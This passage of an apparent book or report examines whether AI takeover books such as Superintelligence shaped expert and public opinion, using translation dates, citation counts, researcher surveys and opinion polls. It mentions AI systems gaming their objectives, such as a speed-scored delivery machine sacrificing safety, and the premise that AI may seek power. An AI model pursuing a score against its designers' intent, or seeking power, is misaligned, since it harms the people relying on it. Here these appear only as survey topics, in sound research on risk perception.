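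Part of the reason is that English-language publishers translate very little. Translations are usually estimated at about 3 percent of the books they publish, though Translation Patterns warns that nobody has good enough data to be precise. Ideas in this field have therefore moved more easily out of English than into it. Lem knew Wiener's earlier work and could answer him in the same year that *God and Golem, Inc.* appeared, but Wiener's American successors could not read Lem's reply unless they knew Polish, Russian or German.

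The delay makes it unlikely that Lem's chapter on governing by black box had much direct influence on the American and British books of the 1980s and 1990s. Translation dates are most useful for ruling out influence in this way, and much less useful for establishing it. If *Superintelligence* made people worry, Germans should in principle have started worrying before Koreans, because the German edition came out in 2014 and the Korean one in 2017. But educated Koreans could read the English edition or watch the talk. And in March 2016, a huge Korean television audience watched DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. A rise in Korean concern after 2017 might owe more to that match than to Bostrom, and the match may well be why a Korean publisher wanted the book.

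### Citations in a growing field

Sales measure a book's reach among the general public, and citations its reach among scholars, a much smaller group that includes the people building AI. Counting citations is harder than it sounds.

A book's citation count depends on the database used. In 2021, the information scientist Alberto Martín-Martín and colleagues compared several databases using about 3 million citations to well-known academic works from 2006. Google Scholar included 88 percent of the citations, Scopus 57 percent and the Web of Science 52 percent. Google Scholar searches the open web, so it includes theses, reports and preprints that the other two leave out. A book could therefore have about half as many citations again in Google Scholar as in Scopus, and comparing two authors' counts is meaningless if they come from different databases.

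Raw citation counts can be misleading when compared across years because the field has grown. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 242,000 in 2023. If 100 of them cited a hypothetical book in 2013 and 200 cited it in 2023, its citations would have doubled, but the share of AI publications citing it would have fallen by about 16 percent, from 9.8 to 8.3 per 10,000. The book would have needed about 237 citations in 2023 to keep the same share.

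Dividing by the number of AI papers can also overcorrect, because philosophers and lawyers cite Bostrom too, and their fields have grown more slowly. The best approach is to divide the citations from each field by the number of papers in that field, which requires knowing which field every citation comes from.

A large number of citations can also come from a small share of a field's papers. If 1,000 AI papers had cited one book in 2023, which would be a remarkable success, more than 99 percent of that year's AI papers would not have cited it.

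Citation counts also include works that reject the book they cite. In 1975, the physicists Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan read 30 papers on theoretical physics and sorted the references by purpose. They judged about 40 percent perfunctory, meaning that the paper did not really need them, and found that about one in seven rejected the work it cited. Takeover books probably attract more rejection, since people argue about their conclusions more often than about a calculation. When Arthur Samuel wrote in 1981 that Wiener had been almost paranoid about automation, he added to the count of works that discuss Wiener. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's chapter against the idea of takeover does the same for the authors they think are wrong.

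A citation count includes authors who agree with a book, authors who disagree with it and authors who only mention it as an example of its genre. Somebody has to read the sentence around each citation to tell them apart. Software can now do some of this sorting, but most citations are worded neutrally, and "some have warned of extinction (Bostrom, 2014)" could come from a believer or a sceptic. Knowing each citing author's field would help nearly as much. A hundred citations from people who train large models would be better evidence of influence on AI research than a thousand from essays about science fiction.

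Citations can also understate influence. Once an idea is familiar enough, people stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Few biologists cite Darwin when they mention natural selection, and engineers who talk about a "treacherous turn" may similarly see no need to cite *Superintelligence*, where the phrase originated.

Oxford wrote that *Superintelligence* had developed many core concepts of AI alignment, and gave the orthogonality thesis as an example. The thesis has become part of the field's vocabulary, but Bostrom had already named it and argued for it in a 2012 journal article, "The Superintelligent Will", two years before the book came out. Researchers who use the term regularly may therefore have got it from the article rather than the book.

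## What surveys of AI researchers show

Unlike citation counts, surveys measure researchers' beliefs directly. Computer scientists were first surveyed about an AI takeover before most of the books were published. None of the large surveys recorded what respondents had read, so they can't be used to compare readers with non-readers. They are mainly useful for checking whether opinion changed after a book came out.

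### Before *Superintelligence*

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll about the field's future. Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, published some of the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of respondents to that question thought the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many of the 67 answered it. The research group AI Impacts (2015) notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

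That is a lot of worry for 1972. Wiener, Lem and Alfvén had published their books by then, but Lem's was not available in English, and Michie's article cites none of the three. The article also describes a meeting at Lake Como in June 1972, where a working party discussed the danger that city dwellers would come to depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control. Weizenbaum published a similar warning four years later. Powell (2023) studied the meeting and found that researchers such as John McCarthy and Michie predicted risks but put off doing anything about them. Powell called their excuse that 1972 was "too early" disingenuous. Later popular books can't have introduced the idea of takeover to the field, because some of its leading members were already discussing it.

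For a long time afterwards, surveys mostly asked when human-level machines would arrive. In 2006, 123 participants at a Dartmouth College conference answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said never, and another fifty said in more than 50 years. Ray Kurzweil had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before and expected such machines by 2029, but his book had not convinced most of this audience. Only nine of the 123 thought the machines could arrive within 25 years.

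*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mainly describes a survey that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, defining it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely various outcomes for humanity would be if HLMI existed, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

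| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance of HLMI | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on general AI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
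| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

Two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and they were two to four times as worried about catastrophe as the technical researchers in the other two groups. Müller and Bostrom summarised the results as about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad, but the two technical groups put the chance at about one in five.

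The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To find out whether other non-respondents agreed, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 at random and pressed them by email to respond. The three who did gave answers that did not suggest non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later than respondents did, but three people are too few to conclude much from.

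In this case the survey influenced the book. The most cited researchers learned from their invitation that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*, and he used the predicted dates in its first chapter. He added that he thought respondents put too little probability on later dates.

### A poll against the book

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, set out to show that most experts disagreed with Bostrom. In March 2016, AAAI, the American professional association for AI, sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with a long record of important work. The question named Bostrom's book, quoted its definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 fellows (41 percent) replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent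 chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5 percent of the fellows as agreeing with him.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat to humanity. Russell was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and his own respondents had mostly given distant dates too. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the headline could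 equally have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

They were right about the question, since a person can expect a danger in 40 years and still want to prepare for it, as many people do with climate change. But their own evidence was thin. They wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 percent chance of an "on balance bad" or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

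Etzioni answered that scientists should assess claims about risk using data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He apologised that his article had quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

The dispute is better evidence that *Superintelligence* was well known than that it was persuasive. By 2016 a prominent researcher thought the book influenced the news enough to justify polling the field's senior members. But his poll has no earlier round to compare with, and it doesn't show whether the fellows who answered "never" had read the book.

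### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the only survey on this subject in which large numbers of AI researchers have answered nearly the same questions over several years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compare them with the first, in 2016. In the first two rounds, they invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. They define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's.

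| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that its effect is extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance that its effect is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

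Grace ran the survey again in 2024. At the end of October 2025 she was still describing the results as "coming soon".

Between 2022 and 2023, the median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change. The mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If five researchers answer 0, 2, 5, 20 and 43 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 14. If the two highest answers then fall to 12 and 26 percent, the mean drops to 9 but the median stays at 5. The median also stays the same because people tend to choose round numbers. In 2023, 42 percent of researchers gave a chance below 5 percent and 38 percent gave 10 percent or more. The other 20 percent answered 5 percent or slightly above, so either of the outer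 groups could have grown by several points without shifting the median.

The mean fell in the year when OpenAI released ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters warned about AI, and the public became more alarmed. Researchers also brought forward their estimate for HLMI by 13 years. By this measure, researchers became slightly less afraid, which suggests that press coverage and bestsellers did not simply make everyone more afraid.

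Some of the fall may come from who answered. Only 559 of the 738 participants in 2022 answered the question about outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If unworried people were more likely than worried people to give up early in 2022, the mean for that year was too high. The conferences added in 2023 probably don't explain the fall, since NeurIPS and ICML authors gave much the same answers that year as the full sample.

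Müller and Bostrom's survey provides a rough baseline from before *Superintelligence* because, like ESPAI, it asked people to divide 100 percent between five outcomes. In 2013, the 29 respondents from its group of most cited researchers gave catastrophe a mean probability of 8 percent. ESPAI's participants gave it a mean of 9 percent ten years later. The 2013 sample is too small to be a good baseline, and the two surveys defined HLMI differently, but the comparison gives no clear sign that technical researchers as a group came to think catastrophe more likely in the decade after Bostrom's book.

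The share of researchers who wanted more safety research did rise, by 21 points between 2016 and 2023. Of those points, 19 came by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and the open letters. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The timing therefore rules out the events of 2023 as the main cause, but not *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* or *The Precipice*, which all came out between the first two survey rounds.

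In those same six years, language models began to write fluent text and newspapers exposed biased software in courts and hiring, which may also have affected researchers' answers. The field also grew so fast that many of the researchers who answered in 2022 had not been publishing in 2016, so the average could have shifted without anyone changing their mind. And ESPAI's definition of safety research covers any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, which a researcher could support without considering takeover.

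### Which framing researchers accept

One set of ESPAI questions comes close to measuring a single framing, the literal-instruction framing, over time. It starts with a summary of an argument Russell published in 2014, that a machine maximising a score will often push anything the score leaves out to an extreme. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a delivery company's machine that earns points only for speed may give up a great deal of safety to save a few seconds.

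The share of respondents who called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 54 percent in 2023. Respondents in 2023 also rated it as harder and more valuable to work on than those in 2016 had, although most still did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

Russell made the same argument at length in *Human Compatible* in 2019, so the timing is consistent with his book having had an effect. But researchers could also have learned it from experience, since by 2022 many had seen a program earn a high score in a way its designer had not intended, sometimes in their own laboratory. The survey questions also present the argument before asking for an opinion on it, so the answers measure how convincing it seems on a quick reading, not how many people already knew it.

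Researchers seem less convinced that AI systems will seek power, the central premise of the seizure framing. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. The survey also covered eleven worrying scenarios, and 86 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes. Ranked by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals gradually reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth.

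These questions use different scales, so their results can be compared only loosely. But if popular books were the main source of researchers' views, one would expect the power-seeking machine scenario to score higher, since it has dominated the books since 2013.

Opinion on the intelligence explosion, which Bostrom did more than anyone to popularise, hardly moved either. ESPAI respondents judged the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave it an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The median probability that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI also stayed at 10 percent, while the median for within 30 years rose from 50 to 60 percent.

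In 2023, 55 percent of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59 percent the year before. These answers are not necessarily a rejection of the books, because the question did not mention them and respondents may have had films in mind. A researcher can also believe that the public fears the wrong thing and still see a 5 percent chance of disaster.

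### Other surveys, other answers

Grace and colleagues also collected results from other surveys of experts, which vary a great deal.

| Year | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 524 of 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors | Chance that HLMI's effect is extremely bad | Median 2% |
| 2022 | 327 of 6,323 researchers in computational linguistics | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
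| 2022 | Experts and skilled forecasters in a forecasting tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians from 0.38% to 4.75% |
| 2023 | 216 computer science professors | How they feel about where AI will end up | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |

The 2019 result does not fit a steady rise in concern. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences about the same five outcomes and got a median of 2 percent, lower than in 2016, although *Superintelligence* had been out for five years and *Life 3.0* for two. Researchers may have become less worried and then more worried again, but it seems more likely that medians this small vary by a few points from one sample to the next.

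Participants in the forecasting tournament estimated only the chance of literal extinction, whereas ESPAI's questions also cover similarly bad outcomes. The median estimate was 0.38 percent among the 88 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, 3 percent among AI experts, and 4.75 percent among 15 specialists in existential risk.

People who choose to work on a danger tend to think it is serious. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found a median estimate of 25 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a higher median, around 50 percent, among the audience for a talk at Harvard before it began. Writers can therefore find an alarming or reassuring figure from "experts" by choosing which group to cite.

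Specialists may be more worried because worried people become specialists, or because studying the arguments makes people worried. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's reason for expecting almost any machine to seek survival and resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts like this one.

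Either explanation would produce that pattern. The 21 percent figure is more informative because it means that, eleven years after *Superintelligence* came out, about four in five of these experts did not recognise the name of one of its main premises. Some of them probably knew the idea without its name, but few are likely to have studied Bostrom's argument closely.

More recent work suggests that opinion has moved since 2023, though in ways that are hard to connect to takeover books. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in several rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so a bad stock market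 crash would count. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including inequality and unemployment, environmental harm and the centralisation of power.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35 percent said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future and 39 percent said faster progress would. The questions in the two surveys differ, but a shift of that size would not be surprising given what AI became able to do in those three years.

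In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. A petition can't replace a survey because it doesn't show how many people declined to sign. The signatories point out that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warn that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. I. J. Good described much the same process in 1965, and the signatories' own companies were now trying to bring it about.

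### People who did not reply

About 85 percent of the people invited to the 2023 ESPAI did not take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had.

Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so people who found talk of extinction silly had little reason to stay away. Participants received $50, which should attract people who have no strong feelings about the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people quit over the extinction questions. She compared her response rate with that of Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, whose 2025 survey of AI researchers was 53 percent larger but got replies from only 4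 percent of those invited, which implies more than 100,000 invitations. She also criticised that survey for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace is not a neutral judge of a competing survey, but a higher response rate leaves less room for bias from who chooses to respond.

Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the topic had come up in a few conversations at most, the median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as among all respondents. A large turnout of AI safety enthusiasts therefore does not explain the median.

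The same result means that reading the books can't explain the 5 percent, although second-hand versions of their argument might. The next answer up, "a moderate amount", gave the example of someone who reads something about the subject now and again, which is the closest ESPAI comes to asking about reading. Researchers below that level had probably not read a 300-page book on superintelligence, and they gave the same median. Those who had thought more about the subject did tend to give higher figures, but they may have been worried before they gave it much thought.

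Grace accepts that some people decline to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't replied. Twelve did, and two of them gave such reasons, one of which was that long-term risks take attention away from systemic problems. She thinks the effect on the results is small, and a simple calculation suggests she is right unless many sceptics refuse. If nine of every 100 invited researchers refused on principle and would all have answered zero, and the other 91 resembled the people who replied in 2023, then 47 of the 100 would be below 5 percent, instead of 42, and the median would still be 5 percent. If 14 refused on principle, more than half would be below 5 percent and the median would fall.

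### What the numbers mean

Wording is at least as much of a problem as non-response. Grace and colleagues asked a random part of their 2023 sample for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent. They asked another part for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second median should not be higher than the first. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. Takeover books also supply vivid causes and might affect readers in a similar way, though here a few words in a questionnaire were enough.

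Researchers' estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In the main ESPAI question, people divide 100 percent between five outcomes, and the mean for "extremely bad" in 2023 was 9 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that when they could type in a probability of extinction or disempowerment, the median was also 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent. The difference was larger when Grace and colleagues asked about dates. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although the two should be nearly equivalent. That gap is bigger than any change in their predictions between 2016 and 2023.

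Some critics suspect that people who say 5 percent mean something much smaller. The organisers of the 2022 tournament found that members of the public gave answers almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to reply in the form "1 in X". Grace answers that somebody who thinks the risk is one in a million, and feels they must type a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. She also points out that many respondents typed much larger numbers, which nobody would choose to mean "practically nothing".

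She concedes a different problem with the wording, which is that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" combines two outcomes. Some respondents wrote in that they were thinking of something other than extinction. Newspapers dropped the distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) describes many headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. A researcher who feared a permanent dictatorship run with AI, rather than extinction, would also have contributed to that figure.

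### The same people on both sides

People who survey AI researchers about takeover often know the people who write books about it, and some do both. Bostrom ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller. Toby Ord helped to word its questions, and later drew on expert opinion about AI timelines in *The Precipice*. Dafoe, who defended Bostrom against Etzioni, co-wrote the first ESPAI. Russell's argument became an ESPAI question, and Grace and colleagues thank Max Tegmark for his help. Their funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on AI risk. Some of the 2022 invitations carried the logo of Bostrom's institute at Oxford or of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI.

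Grace replies that invitations with different logos got similar response rates, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment. She also says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to participants to reduce bias, and she argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then reintroduce it.

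The published results support her. Dafoe also co-wrote the 2019 survey, which had an unusually low median of 2 percent. Grace and her colleagues reported the fall in the mean and the 55 percent who blamed misunderstandings, neither of which helps the case for alarm.

The connection shows more clearly in the surveys' questions. Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for their questionnaire to avoid phrases already associated with a particular camp. ESPAI adopted the term and their scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and it includes questions about an intelligence explosion. Etzioni, a sceptic, asked only for a date in his poll. Researchers could answer ESPAI's questions freely, but they had not chosen them, and the answers reached a wide audience. By Grace's account, the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed academic paper in the world in 2017.

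## What opinion polls show

Pollsters were asking Americans about thinking machines by 1963, nine years before the 1972 poll of computer scientists. Polls of the public usually have better samples than expert surveys, and a few have kept a question's exact wording for years, which the timing test requires. Their weakness is that most of the questions are about whether people like AI or expect it to destroy jobs, and someone can have strong feelings about both without ever having considered a takeover.

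### Unease before the books

Robert S. Lee, a researcher at IBM, surveyed about 3,000 American adults in 1963, the year before Norbert Wiener published *God and Golem, Inc.*, and published the results in 1970. *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (Noble and O'Connor) summarises Lee's results as showing that people held two beliefs about the "electronic computer". One was that it was a tool for human purposes. The other, which Lee called the "awesome thinking machine" view, was that it acted more or less on its own. The two beliefs were independent, so someone who found computers useful was about as likely as anyone else to find them unsettling. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) describes the public of 1963 as regarding the computer as awesome but useful.

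In a 1971 national survey by *Time* magazine and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, 54 percent agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40 percent disagreed (Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, 1976). According to Reese and colleagues, slightly more than half of a national sample thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, while even more expected computers to improve life. Joseph Weizenbaum's book about dependence on computers came out five years after the 1971 survey.

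*Creative Computing* put the statement about dehumanising to its own respondents about four years after the *Time* survey, and only 37 percent of adults agreed. But the magazine was for computer enthusiasts, and if its respondents were like its readers, the fall is weak evidence of a change in national opinion.

IBM sold computers and AFIPS represented people who worked with them, so neither had much reason to exaggerate public unease. The later takeover books came out after these surveys, so they can't have caused the unease the surveys found. Newspapers had been writing about "electronic brains" since the 1940s, and films about robots are even older.

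People who distrusted computers in general could still like a particular one. In 1984, Noble and O'Connor questioned 271 users of an Australian university library, partly using Lee's statements. Their distrust of computers varied widely, but 95.6 percent approved of the library's new computer catalogue. Similarly, the share of US adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, while opinion of AI got worse, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

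### Disliking AI, fearing for jobs and expecting extinction

In June and July 2026, anyone who wanted to say how many Americans worried about AI could choose between 27, 39 and 84 percent.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 39 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center commissioned the survey. People who dislike AI-generated pictures, fear for their privacy or expect machines to exterminate humanity could all have given this answer.

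*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent expected extinction without naming it, so about 2 percent did both. Roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction therefore made AI a top issue, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. Either most of these voters do not mean "likely" in its usual sense, or they see no point in voting on the issue.

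The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulating AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Eighty-four percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. The statement combines a claim about danger with a request for action, and respondents did not have to give anything up to agree. In the same survey, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Even someone who thought the switch would never be needed would find it hard to oppose.

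The institute's other questions show that support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative offered. 63 percent of respondents chose the ban over no regulation, but 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety standards.

More people worry about AI's effect on jobs than about AI causing human extinction. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 41 percent of workers were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut. Much of the difference between the 30 and 41 percent figures may be because Annenberg also asked about reduced hours. The Seismic Foundation, a group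 of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Polls on extinction can also give very different impressions of public opinion, depending on the question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". That spring, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. Four percent chose AI, and about ten times as many chose nuclear war. These results are compatible, because a person can be somewhat concerned about several dangers and still think one of them much more likely than the rest.

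The relationship between age and concern about AI varies between polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, younger adults were more pessimistic: 47 percent of those under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. Quinnipiac found little difference between generations in the share who were concerned, except among the very oldest. The institute recruited through online panels that anyone can join, while the other two pollsters drew random samples, and the questions also differed. Comparing figures from different polls is therefore a poor way to measure change.

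In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences, the same questions about AI. It published the results in April 2025. Seventeen percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of the experts. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts. The experts are more likely to have encountered the argument that AI could take over, so the gap is some evidence against the view that this argument is the main source of public pessimism. The evidence is not conclusive, because experts also earn their living from AI, which may make them more optimistic.

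### How large a change a poll can detect

Suppose a pollster interviews a simple random sample of 1,000 adults, and half say they are worried. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from interviewing 1,000 people instead of everyone, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The margin of error for a single poll is 1.96 times the standard error, or 3.1 points, which is the familiar figure of about three points. When two polls are compared, both have chance errors, so the margin is √2 times as large, or 4.4 points.

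Real polls are less precise than simple random samples of the same size. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from groups that are hard to reach, so a few unusual people can have a large effect on the result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey, meaning its variance was 1.67 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. The margin of error on the change between two simple random samples of 1,000 people is about 4.4 points. With this design effect, it rises to 4.4 × √1.67, or about 5.7 points.

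A real shift of 5.7 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. A shift has to be about 8 points, or 21 million adults in the United States, to have a four in five chance of being detected.

Pollsters can measure changes in opinion more precisely by interviewing the same people again. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both the spring and the summer of 2026. Comparing each person's two answers reduced the margin of error on the change in expected impact from 4.8 points to 3.7, which is still far too large to detect a book's direct effect on its own readers.

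### Before and after *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. The best polls from before and after that date are Eurobarometer surveys, which the European Commission funds. In February and March 2012, interviewers asked nearly 27,000 people across the European Union for their general view of robots, and 70 percent had a positive one. In late November and early December 2014, 64 percent of nearly 28,000 people did. The margin of error for the whole Union is only about one point with samples that large, so the fall is too large to be sampling error.

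Bostrom's book probably had little to do with the fall in approval of robots between the first two surveys. It had been on sale for about five of the 33 months between them and had not yet been translated into most of the European Union's languages. When the European Commission asked again in March 2017, this time about "robots and artificial intelligence", 61 percent were positive. Approval therefore fell by about two points a year up to the end of 2014 and by little more than one point a year afterwards, when the book had had time to spread. The share who thought robots take people's jobs was 70 percent in both earlier surveys and 72 percent in 2017. None of these questions is about takeover, but the answers show no sign of a change in direction after 2014.

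The American evidence is closer to the subject but starts too late to show a change in opinion. In the spring of 2015, Monmouth University in New Jersey asked about 1,000 adults how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could one day threaten the existence of the human race. Forty-four percent were very or somewhat worried, but Monmouth had not asked the question before the book came out. A British poll that YouGov conducted for the British Science Association, published in March 2016, also lacks an earlier result for comparison. Of about 2,000 adults, 36 percent thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival.

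Even a perfect pair of polls would have had trouble separating the effect of Bostrom's book from that of warnings by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who were much more famous than Bostrom. Hawking, a physicist, warned about superintelligent machines in *The Independent* in May 2014, in an article he wrote with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. That warning is a confounder because it came two months before the book and was not prompted by its publication. In December, while the Eurobarometer interviews were under way, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August and compared AI to summoning a demon in October, so his warnings after August may have spread Bostrom's influence to people who would never read the book.

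Newspapers offer a longer record than polls. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) uses *New York Times* articles as a proxy for public opinion. It found growing worry about loss of control, but it also found that discussion of AI began to rise sharply in 2009, five years before *Superintelligence*, and was more often hopeful than gloomy throughout. Readers may have skipped these articles or disagreed with them.

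### The jump in 2023

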